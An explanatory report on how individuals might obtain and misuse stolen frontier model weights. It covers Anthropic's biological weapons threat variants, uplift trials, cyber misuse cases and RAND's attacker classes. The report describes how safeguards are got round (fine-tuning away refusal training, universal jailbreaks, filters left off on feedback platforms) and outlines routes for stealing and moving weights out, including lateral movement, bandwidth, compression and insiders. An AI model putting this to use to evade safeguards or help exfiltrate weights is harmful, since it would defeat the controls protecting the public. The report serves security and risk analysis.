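# Threat modelling for misuse of stolen frontier model weights by individuals

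## What stolen model weights are and why individuals are considered separately

The weights of an AI model are the numbers its developer produces by training it. Together with the code to run them, they make up the finished model. They are stored in computer files, so someone can copy them. A person who obtains the weights of a frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time) can run it on other machines, where the developer cannot see what it is used for or turn it off.

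The danger of stolen model weights depends a great deal on who has them. A foreign intelligence service, a rival company and a lone person with a grudge differ in what they could steal, what they could do with it and what they could do without it. For a lone person or very small group, the question is how much stolen weights would add to the harm they could already do by other means.

### Weights, training and inference

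Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is a number that represents the strength of one connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, the developer feeds the model examples, and when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode patterns in the data.

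Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and human feedback, which takes a lot of human labour.

Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. The weights stay fixed while the computer passes a request through the layers, with no training data to collect and no failed experiments to pay for. RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how developers could protect their weights, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimated inference cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments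 that a model processes, about four for every three words.) At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words.

Those numbers are from 2024, for models that are now old, so they are only a rough guide. Newer "reasoning" systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so each answer takes more computing. A price per token also leaves out the upfront cost of hardware that can hold a large model. But a thief doesn't have to pay for training, the expense that kept almost everyone else from having such a model.

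According to RAND, a thief needs the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins, as well as computing power for inference. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because it is much less information, more employees have to know it, an engineer could memorise it, and an attacker might be able to work it out from the weights. RAND therefore concentrates on protecting the weights. It judges that once an attacker has them, abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible". That judgement is about attackers in general and doesn't establish whether one person on a modest budget could do it.

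### Hosted and self-hosted models

Most people use a frontier model through a hosted service, without having access to its weights. The developer, or a cloud company working with it, keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send them. As ekr (2026) points out in *AI Security Policy*, using a hosted model means handing your data to the provider and trusting the provider not to misuse it. An honest user may reasonably dislike this, but the same arrangement makes it possible for the developer to control how the model is used.

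Because the requests pass through its systems, the developer can log and filter them, change or withhold the answers, and close the accounts of users it suspects of misuse. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes abuse by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. A developer can report only the abuse it can see, and it sees very little of what happens on other people's machines.

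Self-hosting means running a model on hardware that one owns or rents, outside the developer's control. Rented hardware counts because its owner is not the model's developer and may know little about what the customer is running. Plenty of self-hosting is legitimate. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download, and people run these models to keep sensitive data on their own machines or to adapt a model to a language that the big companies neglect.

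A self-hosted copy also doesn't receive the developer's updates. When the developer of a hosted model discovers a weakness in its safeguards, it can repair the weakness for every user at once. It can't repair copies it doesn't control, and it can't recall them either, as Bengio and colleagues stress in the case of open-weight models. This mostly helps someone who wants to misuse the model, because a trick that works on the copy today will still work next year. But the copy also misses the developer's later improvements, and the field moves so fast that a stolen frontier model doesn't stay at the frontier for long.

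A stolen account differs from stolen weights because someone who logs in with another customer's credentials is still using the hosted service. The developer can still see the traffic and can end the access by cancelling the credentials.

### Which safeguards travel with the copy

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the weights. They may remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or apply "unlearning" methods that try to suppress its knowledge of a particular subject. Other safeguards operate around the model while it runs, such as input and output filters, user monitoring, and checks on who gets an account. A stolen copy of the weights includes only the trained-in safeguards.

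Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how much a developer can depend on safeguards that a thief would not get by copying the weights. To keep its more capable models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on classifier guards, separate systems that check a hosted model's inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous ones. It also vets customers who need an exemption from the guards, pays outside hackers to find ways past them, and hires firms to search the dark web for bypass methods on sale.

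Even at the developer, such measures protect only the traffic they are connected to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, which generated around 133 million exchanges. During those eleven months the model still had its trained-in safeguards but not the classifiers, which a stolen copy would lack permanently.

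The refusal training that remains in stolen weights is fairly weak protection on its own. Someone with the weights can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. Retraining may not be necessary, because Anthropic notes that many publicly known universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that defeat safeguards across most questions in a domain, get around the refusals of most current models that have no classifier guards.

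Knowledge left out of a model's training is harder to restore. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning than defences the developer adds after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. Anthropic has removed some such data from its own training sets, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could effectively reverse the removal by fine-tuning. A lone amateur may not be sophisticated enough to do this.

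Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen weights pose similar risks to open-weight models, except that the stolen model may come without any mitigations. A developer that intends to publish its weights knows that others will try to remove the safeguards, and can test the effects beforehand. OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models adversarially before releasing them in 2025, and reported that the results stayed below its high-capability thresholds. The developer of a closed model can expect its safeguards to stay in place, so it has less reason to make sure that the weights are safe without them.

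### Who counts as an individual

A threat model states who might cause a harm, with what resources and by which steps, and what would stop them. Writing one requires specifying details that are easy to leave vague in conversation. For example, "Terrorists could steal an AI and build a weapon" doesn't specify how many people are involved, what they know, how they get the model or where they might fail, and the risk depends on each of these.

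Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who try to make known kinds of weapons, and the second covers expert-backed teams with moderate resources who try to develop new and far more destructive ones. Anthropic rates the risk from individuals and small groups as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from expert-backed teams as low, with substantial uncertainty. It recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft if a model could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and that they adopt much stronger security if it could help the expert-backed teams.

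An individual actor is one person or a very small group with modest money, skill and time, and no state or large organisation behind them. A criminal group can pool its money, divide up the work and hire people with the skills it lacks. A rival company already has engineers and data centres, and would probably want the weights for commercial reasons. A state can use intelligence services and bribery, and can keep trying for years. RAND sorts attackers by capability into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and most individuals belong towards the bottom.

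RAND's middle class of attackers includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, who have very different chances of reaching the weights. An employee acting alone on a small budget may still have access that an outsider could spend years trying to get. Similarly, Anthropic believes that most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

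The better reason to treat individuals separately is that they have the most to gain from a model's help. An untrained person has no scientists to consult, as a state weapons programme does. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries spread over weeks if not months. People in that position are usually badly placed to steal a frontier model, but there can be exceptions because hacking and laboratory work are different skills, and a gifted hacker may know no biology.

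### The puzzle and the four access routes

In theory, stolen weights are what such a person would want. Anthropic worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly or make the model's answers worse, because they would be of little use over a project that lasts months. A working copy of the weights has neither drawback, and its owner can ask as many questions as the hardware allows without a company reading them.

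An individual would have difficulty both obtaining stolen weights and using them. Anthropic believes most attackers would find it very hard to steal its weights, though the company is assessing its own defences. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND does, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. After a theft, the individual would still have to find the hardware and get a very large model running. It would be easier to start with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. By late 2025, the best of these were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

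Anthropic's own list of the ways in which someone might get lasting help from its models reflects this. It puts publicly known universal jailbreaks first, as the most likely variant of the threat, and places both kinds of weight theft among the less likely ones. With open-weight models added, the possibilities come down to four access routes, or ways of getting a model's help:

1. **Misusing the developer's own service:** the person uses a hosted model and tries to get past its safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a stolen account or a series of harmless-looking questions.
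2. **Downloading an open-weight model:** the person takes weights that a developer has published and runs them without the developer's oversight.
3. **Stealing the weights:** the person breaks into a developer's systems, or abuses a position inside the company, and then self-hosts the copy.
4. **Using weights that someone else stole:** a more capable thief does the hard part, and the person obtains the copy or gets access to a service that runs it.

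The marginal risk of a theft is the difference between what a person could do with the stolen model and what the same person could do by the best remaining route. This difference is small if a freely downloadable model would serve the purpose nearly as well, but it could be large if no open-weight model is good enough and hosted services successfully block the misuse.

The fourth route complicates the calculation because people who want to do harm need not be able to steal the weights themselves. A single theft by a criminal group or a state could, in principle, supply many such people. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and acting to shut it down. Avoiding detection and shutdown may be hard for a public service, but it is less obviously hard for a copy shared quietly among a few people.

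## How a threat model for an individual user is built

Before asking how somebody would get hold of a model, it helps to know what they are trying to do and how much help they would need. A threat model for an individual user goes through roughly these steps:

1. Choose the harm.
2. Profile the actor: skill, money, time, motive and tolerance of detection.
3. List the stages of the project.
4. Find the stages where a model's help would matter.
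5. Estimate how much help the person needs, and for how long.
6. List the access routes that could supply it.
7. State what evidence would change the model.

The order of the questions is useful because the early answers constrain the later ones. For example, a user who needs one good answer from the model can use routes that would not work for someone who needs six months of advice.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a good worked example because Anthropic takes a definite position at most of these steps, and later events have already tested some of those positions.

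### The harm and the actor

Anthropic focuses on the making of known chemical or biological weapons. It gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, partly because of the damage they could do. It cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, whereas it thinks a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of this analysis for now because a language model mostly supplies knowledge, and access to materials is a bigger obstacle to making those weapons.

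A threat model built around one harm leaves others out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition of Anthropic's report, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it odd that the company still excludes cyberattacks from its core threat models. The argument for excluding them is that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. That may be right, but a model of pandemic risk is then of little use for understanding what most malicious individuals do with AI.

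Anthropic describes the actor more vaguely, as someone with modest resources, perhaps an undergraduate science degree, and months to spend. This person wants to commit mass murder, for reasons that may never become known. Anthropic doesn't put a figure on "modest", and it discusses tolerance of detection mainly in connection with buying a jailbreak on the black market, since the purchase could expose the buyer. Tolerance of detection deserves more attention, because someone who expects to die in an attack may not care about being identified afterwards but still has to avoid it for the months beforehand, and a hosted service keeps records.

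The user's skill level is also uncertain. The Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that the users in the biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were scientific researchers. The newspaper wrote that they used the models "to develop biological weapons", which is stronger than Anthropic's own category name, "biological misuse", so it would be rash to infer what they intended. A trained biologist working alone is also an individual actor, and needs less help from a model than a novice does.

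Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI when making known weapons, because they could make them anyway. thezvi mostly disagrees, since making a task much easier still matters even for people who could already do it. The objection has some force for a lone biologist, who may be able to do the work in principle but never do it because it is so laborious.

### The stages, and where help would count

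Developers don't publish detailed lists of the stages. In general terms, the person has to form a plan, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and use the result. Failure at any stage ends the project, so a model can help enormously with one stage and barely change the overall chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 50% chance of producing a workable plan and a 2% chance of carrying it out. A perfect planning assistant would raise their overall chance from 1% to 2%.

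Anthropic thinks AI could relieve shortages of knowledge and skill and automate some of the work. What a person could do with the model should be compared with what they could do using the public internet, because search engines, textbooks and videos are available without the model. The biggest dispute is about tacit knowledge, the ability to turn theory into practice. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about its importance, and gives this as one reason it can't translate its test results into real-world risk.

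Written tests of a model's knowledge don't show how much it would help a novice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on a virology test with images on which human experts scored 22.1%, and older, weaker models also beat the experts. If any model that outscored virologists could turn a novice into a virologist, the danger would already be acute. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) come close to saying that it is. They argue from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But a user with guidance may still fail, and measuring how much a model helps requires giving it to some people and withholding it from others.

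### What the uplift trials found

In Anthropic's planning trial, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the others had Claude with its safeguards off. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, give or take 13 points, which was 2.53 times the control group's 25%. Plans written with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score.

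The 63% is a score for a written plan and doesn't directly measure the chance of making a weapon. All the participants hit critical failures, and a plan with a fatal error fails even if the rest of it is good. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level of uplift that would call for its stronger safeguards. Opus 4 fell short of this, but Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6.

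*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The researchers gave all participants safety training and a four-hour course in using language models, but no protocol or other guidance. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

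The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) achieved. Nine successes are too few to estimate the ratio of the two rates precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

The partial results look better for the models, with people who had them ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit better than no effect, and they don't fit a tenfold benefit, at least for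 these users and models.

### Why planning and laboratory results differ

Both trials used models from about the middle of 2025, so the age of the models can't explain much of the gap. The headline ratios also contradict each other less than they seem to, since 2.53 is just inside the range of values consistent with the laboratory trial. But the ratios measure different things, because a grader gives partial credit for a mostly correct plan, whereas completing only two of the three core tasks earned no credit on the laboratory trial's main outcome.

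Wrong answers also cause more trouble in a laboratory than in a writing exercise. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA-assembly task they frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. A faster start would help a lot in a two-day writing exercise but much less in an eight-week project, where mistakes come to light later.

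Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the manual work. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants with models became less convinced that it had.

The laboratory trial differed from a real attack. The researchers gave participants an equipped laboratory, which a lone attacker would have to find. On the other hand, the participants worked in four-hour sessions and stopped when the summer ended, while a determined attacker could keep going.

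The trial's biggest limitation is now the age of its models. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included two further uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its newest model, Mythos 5, as capable of significantly helping people to make known weapons, a question it had left open for its models in February. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. From the evidence published with Mythos 5, thezvi thinks there was considerable uplift and that Anthropic changed some of its standards after the fact. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more useful than any number of further written tests. Until that is done, the trial's result of 5.2% against 6.6% is best read as a result about 2025.

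### Does the help have to last?

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the novice needing dozens of queries over weeks or months. But Anthropic admits it is unsure whether someone could get what they need in a single session, for example by drawing up a detailed plan and then carrying it out without further help. If they could, Anthropic says its classifier guards would still reduce the risk, but it would be less confident about how much.

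thezvi agrees that sustained help is more dangerous than a single exchange, but thinks a single exchange could still provide substantial uplift. The argument is about bottlenecks. If a person can do everything except one or two things, one conversation might remove the obstacle. By August, Anthropic was arguing that models' poor strategic judgement made this unlikely, to which thezvi replies that the missing piece might be tactical, or just a particular fact.

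The two trials provide only indirect evidence on this. Hong and colleagues' participants averaged 23 prompts a day, so someone who attended all 39 sessions would have sent about 900, far more than "dozens". Most participants still failed. This suggests that novices rely on a model throughout a project. It doesn't show that this reliance helps, because heavier users were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real advantage. The planning trial shows that two days with a model can produce a much better plan, but that the plan will still contain critical failures. A novice who can't spot those failures would presumably have to come back for more help.

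Specifying the actor resolves much of the disagreement. It is reasonable to assume sustained help for a novice with gaps in every area, but not for a biologist with a single gap. Neither of these trials compared a group given a single session with the model to a group given access throughout, which would test the assumption directly.

How long a project needs the model's help also affects how useful stolen weights are. If it needs months of help, a copy that the developer can't switch off has a real advantage over a jailbreak that the developer will soon fix. If one session is enough, a brief lapse in a hosted service's safeguards would be sufficient, and theft adds less. The overall danger would be higher in that case, but less of it would come from theft.

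### The eight threat variants

With the need for persistent guidance settled, or at least assumed, Anthropic lists the ways in which someone might obtain it from its models. It calls them threat variants and numbers them from 1 to 8. Grouped by what the person does, they branch like this:

- The person gets past the safeguards on the hosted service.
  - They use a highly effective universal jailbreak.
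    - It is publicly known, meaning that an internet search would find it (variant 1, which Anthropic considers the most likely).
    - They discover it themselves (variant 2, "plausible").
    - They get it from someone else, for instance on the black market (variant 3, unlikely).
  - They exploit a trusted customer's exemption from the classifier guards, either by winning approval or by stealing the customer's credentials (variant 4, unlikely "though not implausible").
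  - They do without any of these and ask questions on seemingly harmless topics that add up to something useful (variant 8, unlikely).
- The person uses a copy of the weights.
  - They steal it themselves (variant 5, very challenging for most attackers).
  - Someone else steals it and makes a version without safeguards fairly widely available (variant 6, unlikely).
- Anthropic has redacted variant 7, so there is no telling which branch it belongs to.

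Most of these judgements are about how hard a variant would be for attackers in general. Checking each variant against the actor profile narrows the list further, most of all for variant 5, because few people will both be able to steal the weights and need a model's help to make a weapon.

Anthropic considers Variant 3, in which an attacker buys a jailbreak, unlikely because several conditions would all have to hold. The seller would have to offer the jailbreak only to buyers who won't report it, even though Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for one. The attacker would have to be among those few buyers and accept the risk that the purchase exposes them.

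The list covers only Anthropic's own models, so a threat model centred on the person has to add other developers' open-weight models to it.

The list also missed an existing route. Anthropic later said that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although the classifier guards were not running on those platforms at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks a threat actor could probably have been hired by one of the vendors that staff the platforms, for instance to test the model's defences. This route would not have required a jailbreak, stolen credentials or stolen weights.

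Anthropic searched the transcripts afterwards and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, which assumes that serious misuse would require sustained help. It still retroactively raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

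thezvi is generally suspicious of safety arguments that list some dangers and answer each in turn, but is more open to them for weapons production, where there may be a fixed set of bottlenecks to check. That seems fair for the stages of the project. Access routes are another matter, because they depend on how a company happens to have set up its systems, and a single misapplied setting can create a new one.

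### What would change the model

Anthropic names several factors that would lead it to reconsider, including how long a person needs access to a model before it gives real uplift, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the path to a weapon is. It also watches for public jailbreaks and for leaked credentials from customers with exemptions.

These are the right things to watch, but Anthropic doesn't say what finding would count as a significant change. For example, if novices with a current model completed the core laboratory tasks at several times the rate of a control group, tacit knowledge would look like a much weaker barrier. If people with one session did as well as people with continuous access, the assumption of sustained help would have to be dropped, along with the low priority Anthropic gives to short-lived jailbreaks.

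Writing such conditions down in advance makes it harder to explain a result away later. thezvi expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. There is some basis for this suspicion in Anthropic's companion threat model, about novel weapons, whose trigger used to be AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. The Next Web reports that the trigger is now higher: AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift but don't meet the new test.

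### How cyber misuse differs

The answers are different for a would-be hacker at almost every step. The whole project takes place on computers, so a model can carry out parts of it as well as give advice, and a failed attempt may waste minutes, whereas a failed experiment wastes days. There is also far more evidence from real cases.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Because these are added together, an account with no known victim can still score highly, so the score measures how concerning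 an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The high-risk accounts differed from the rest in using the model for hands-on work inside a network they had already broken into. Most accounts used it to prepare, and 69% got help building tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it for "lateral movement", which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those accounts scored 56.4 points on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation for the number of different techniques an account used was 0.27, and it made no difference whether people used the chat website, the API or a coding tool.

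Some of this pattern is built into the scoring, which gives extra weight to techniques like lateral movement. The weak link with skill is harder to attribute to the scoring, because Guru and colleagues took skill out of the score before they calculated the correlation. An account also may not belong to an individual. The highest-scoring account, with the full 100 points, was used for an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a suspected state-sponsored group. Its operators used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but they had built software around the model that let the model carry out long stretches of an attack by itself.

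The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and moderate skill using the model in live operations, and later cases are consistent with this trend. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a politically motivated hacker working with stolen API keys and several financially motivated individuals, each of whom kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

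For cyber misuse, the profile of a novice held back by lack of skill is already out of date, and the months-long timescale never applied. In one of these cases, an intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, attackers used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks of further attacks. Three weeks might not be long enough for the biological novice in Anthropic's threat model, but a hacker can attack several organisations in that time using somebody else's account, and so has less reason to steal model weights.

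## What it takes to steal the weights

An individual who wanted a frontier model's weights would have to beat the security of a company that spent heavily to produce them. Discussions of how hard this would be usually use terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence of real attacks. It listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It also defined five classes of attacker, estimated each class's chance of success with each vector, and set out five levels of security to stop them.

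*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales unchanged and applies them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND calls its classes of attacker operational capacities, or OCs. RAND defines them by the resources behind an operation:

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | What they start with |
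|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
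| OC3, insiders | Much less expertise than a syndicate | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4, leading state groups | 100 people with varied experience, including in spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

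Most individuals belong in OC1 or OC2, since both definitions describe one person. A professional hacker working alone is a typical OC2 attacker, while someone who knows biology but not computer security would be in OC1 at best. Skill, money and time increase together on RAND's scale, so it doesn't fit every individual perfectly. The would-be biological attacker in Anthropic's threat model has months, longer than an OC2 operation, but may be a worse hacker than an OC1 amateur. The extra time lets them wait for somebody to make a mistake, but that doesn't help much if they wouldn't recognise it.

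Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, one at SL2 most professional opportunists, and so on. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as access logs and multifactor authentication. At SL2, the organisation keeps the weights only on servers, tracks the copies on its network and has outsiders review its security. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive access. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks to adapt, so an organisation could follow every item on a list and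 still have a weakness nobody thought of.

### What RAND's experts thought individuals could do

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class if the score is above 1. Counting the scores in RAND's assessment on that basis gives the following totals:

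| Category of attack | Vectors | Feasible for OC1 | Feasible for OC2 | Feasible for OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
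| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All categories | 38 | 10 | 15 | 29 |

An amateur has some feasible method in five of the nine categories, and a lone professional in six. Their best chances come from social engineering, which means deceiving people into granting access, and from attacking software that the victim has failed to update. For each of these methods, RAND estimates that an amateur has a 40% to 60% chance of success and a professional 60% to 80%.

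Those percentages are not the chances that an attacker with $1,000 and a few days will steal a frontier model. RAND's experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, and a frontier developer ought to have better security. They also counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. In a hypothetical theft with five independent steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%.

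However, the scores describe a single attempt, and RAND points out that more attempts make a success more likely. If a hundred independent attackers each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Real attackers aren't independent, because they face the same defences and one repair can stop many of them at once. But the number of attackers still matters, because the weights only have to be stolen once.

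The scores came from expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion. The experts agreed more about the weaker classes, OC1 to OC3, than about states. The main exception was attacks specific to AI, where they agreed mostly on how uncertain they were.

There is some newer evidence that amateurs can do more than the 2024 scores imply. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even OC1 attackers could feasibly compromise an AI developer's software supply chain, the outside code that the developer builds into its own. RAND's experts had given amateurs the lowest score for this in 2024. The newer ratings are for theft of a developer's techniques, which are easier to reach than weights because they are spread across laptops, documents and conversations. Still, the experts considered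 the barrier low because the software that most AI developers depend on is open, and that would help a weight thief too.

### Getting in, reaching the weights and getting them out

An outside thief has to get into the developer's systems, reach the weights from there, and copy a very large file out without being stopped.

Breaking into the company's systems is the part of the theft that an individual is most likely to manage. RAND notes that Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. But a large company has thousands of devices, and most of them don't give access to the weights. RAND's experts didn't count an attack as successful if it only let the thief run code on a random company device with no useful permissions.

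To get further, the thief has to gain more permissions and move from machine to machine. Few of the banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude for this. RAND estimates that a lone professional has a 40% to 60% chance of expanding illegitimate access at a company with SL1 security.

A developer can make theft much harder, because hardly anyone who works with a model needs to read the whole weights file. Most staff can use the model through an interface that never releases the weights. But the developer needs the weights in several places. RAND considers five environments: training, research, internal use, the public service, and sometimes another organisation's premises. A thief will look for the least protected copy, which may be one that somebody made for convenience and forgot.

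The size of the file is an obstacle in its own right. RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the outbound speed:

- At 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The slower transfer would take longer than the several weeks an OC2 operation lasts, and it would give the defenders three months to notice. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each day (another invented number), the thief would have less than a 1% chance of finishing undetected. At the faster speed, the thief would almost certainly finish before they noticed.

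A company can't slow all of its outgoing traffic, because it has to serve customers. A 750-word answer is roughly 4,500 bytes as plain text, so 1 megabit per second would carry fewer than 30 such answers a second, far too few for a popular service. The limit has to apply to the machines that hold the weights, and the developer has to make sure that data can't leave them by a faster route. RAND's benchmark doesn't include hardware-enforced limits until SL4, so a developer that has prepared only for individuals and criminals may not have them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing the weights can considerably weaken the protection that their size provides.

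### Insiders and contractors

The thief may also be an insider. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with the crime syndicates because stopping them takes a comparable investment, even though an insider may need no special hacking skill. One of RAND's examples is a senior member of the developer's research team.

A company can be well protected against individual outsiders but still vulnerable to insiders. SL2 is supposed to stop a lone professional hacker, yet its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Limiting network speed may not help much against someone who works in the building and can carry out a storage device.

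To defend against insiders at SL3, the developer gives fewer people access, monitors how they use it and routinely searches its data centres for unauthorised devices. It also requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. This is particularly useful against individuals, because a dishonest employee then has to deceive a colleague or recruit one, and a colleague who is told the plan might report it.

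Contractors vary too much to treat as one group. The workers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms could talk to its models, but copying the weights requires far more access than that. A contractor who maintains the servers may be much closer to having it. RAND lists vendors with access to information as a separate attack vector, but gives outsiders in OC1 and OC2 its lowest score for exploiting them. It gives them the same score for bribing or extorting an employee, while it gives OC3 attackers a 60% to 80% chance of doing so. A lone outsider will probably struggle to get an insider's help, so an insider who acts on their own initiative is the more realistic case.

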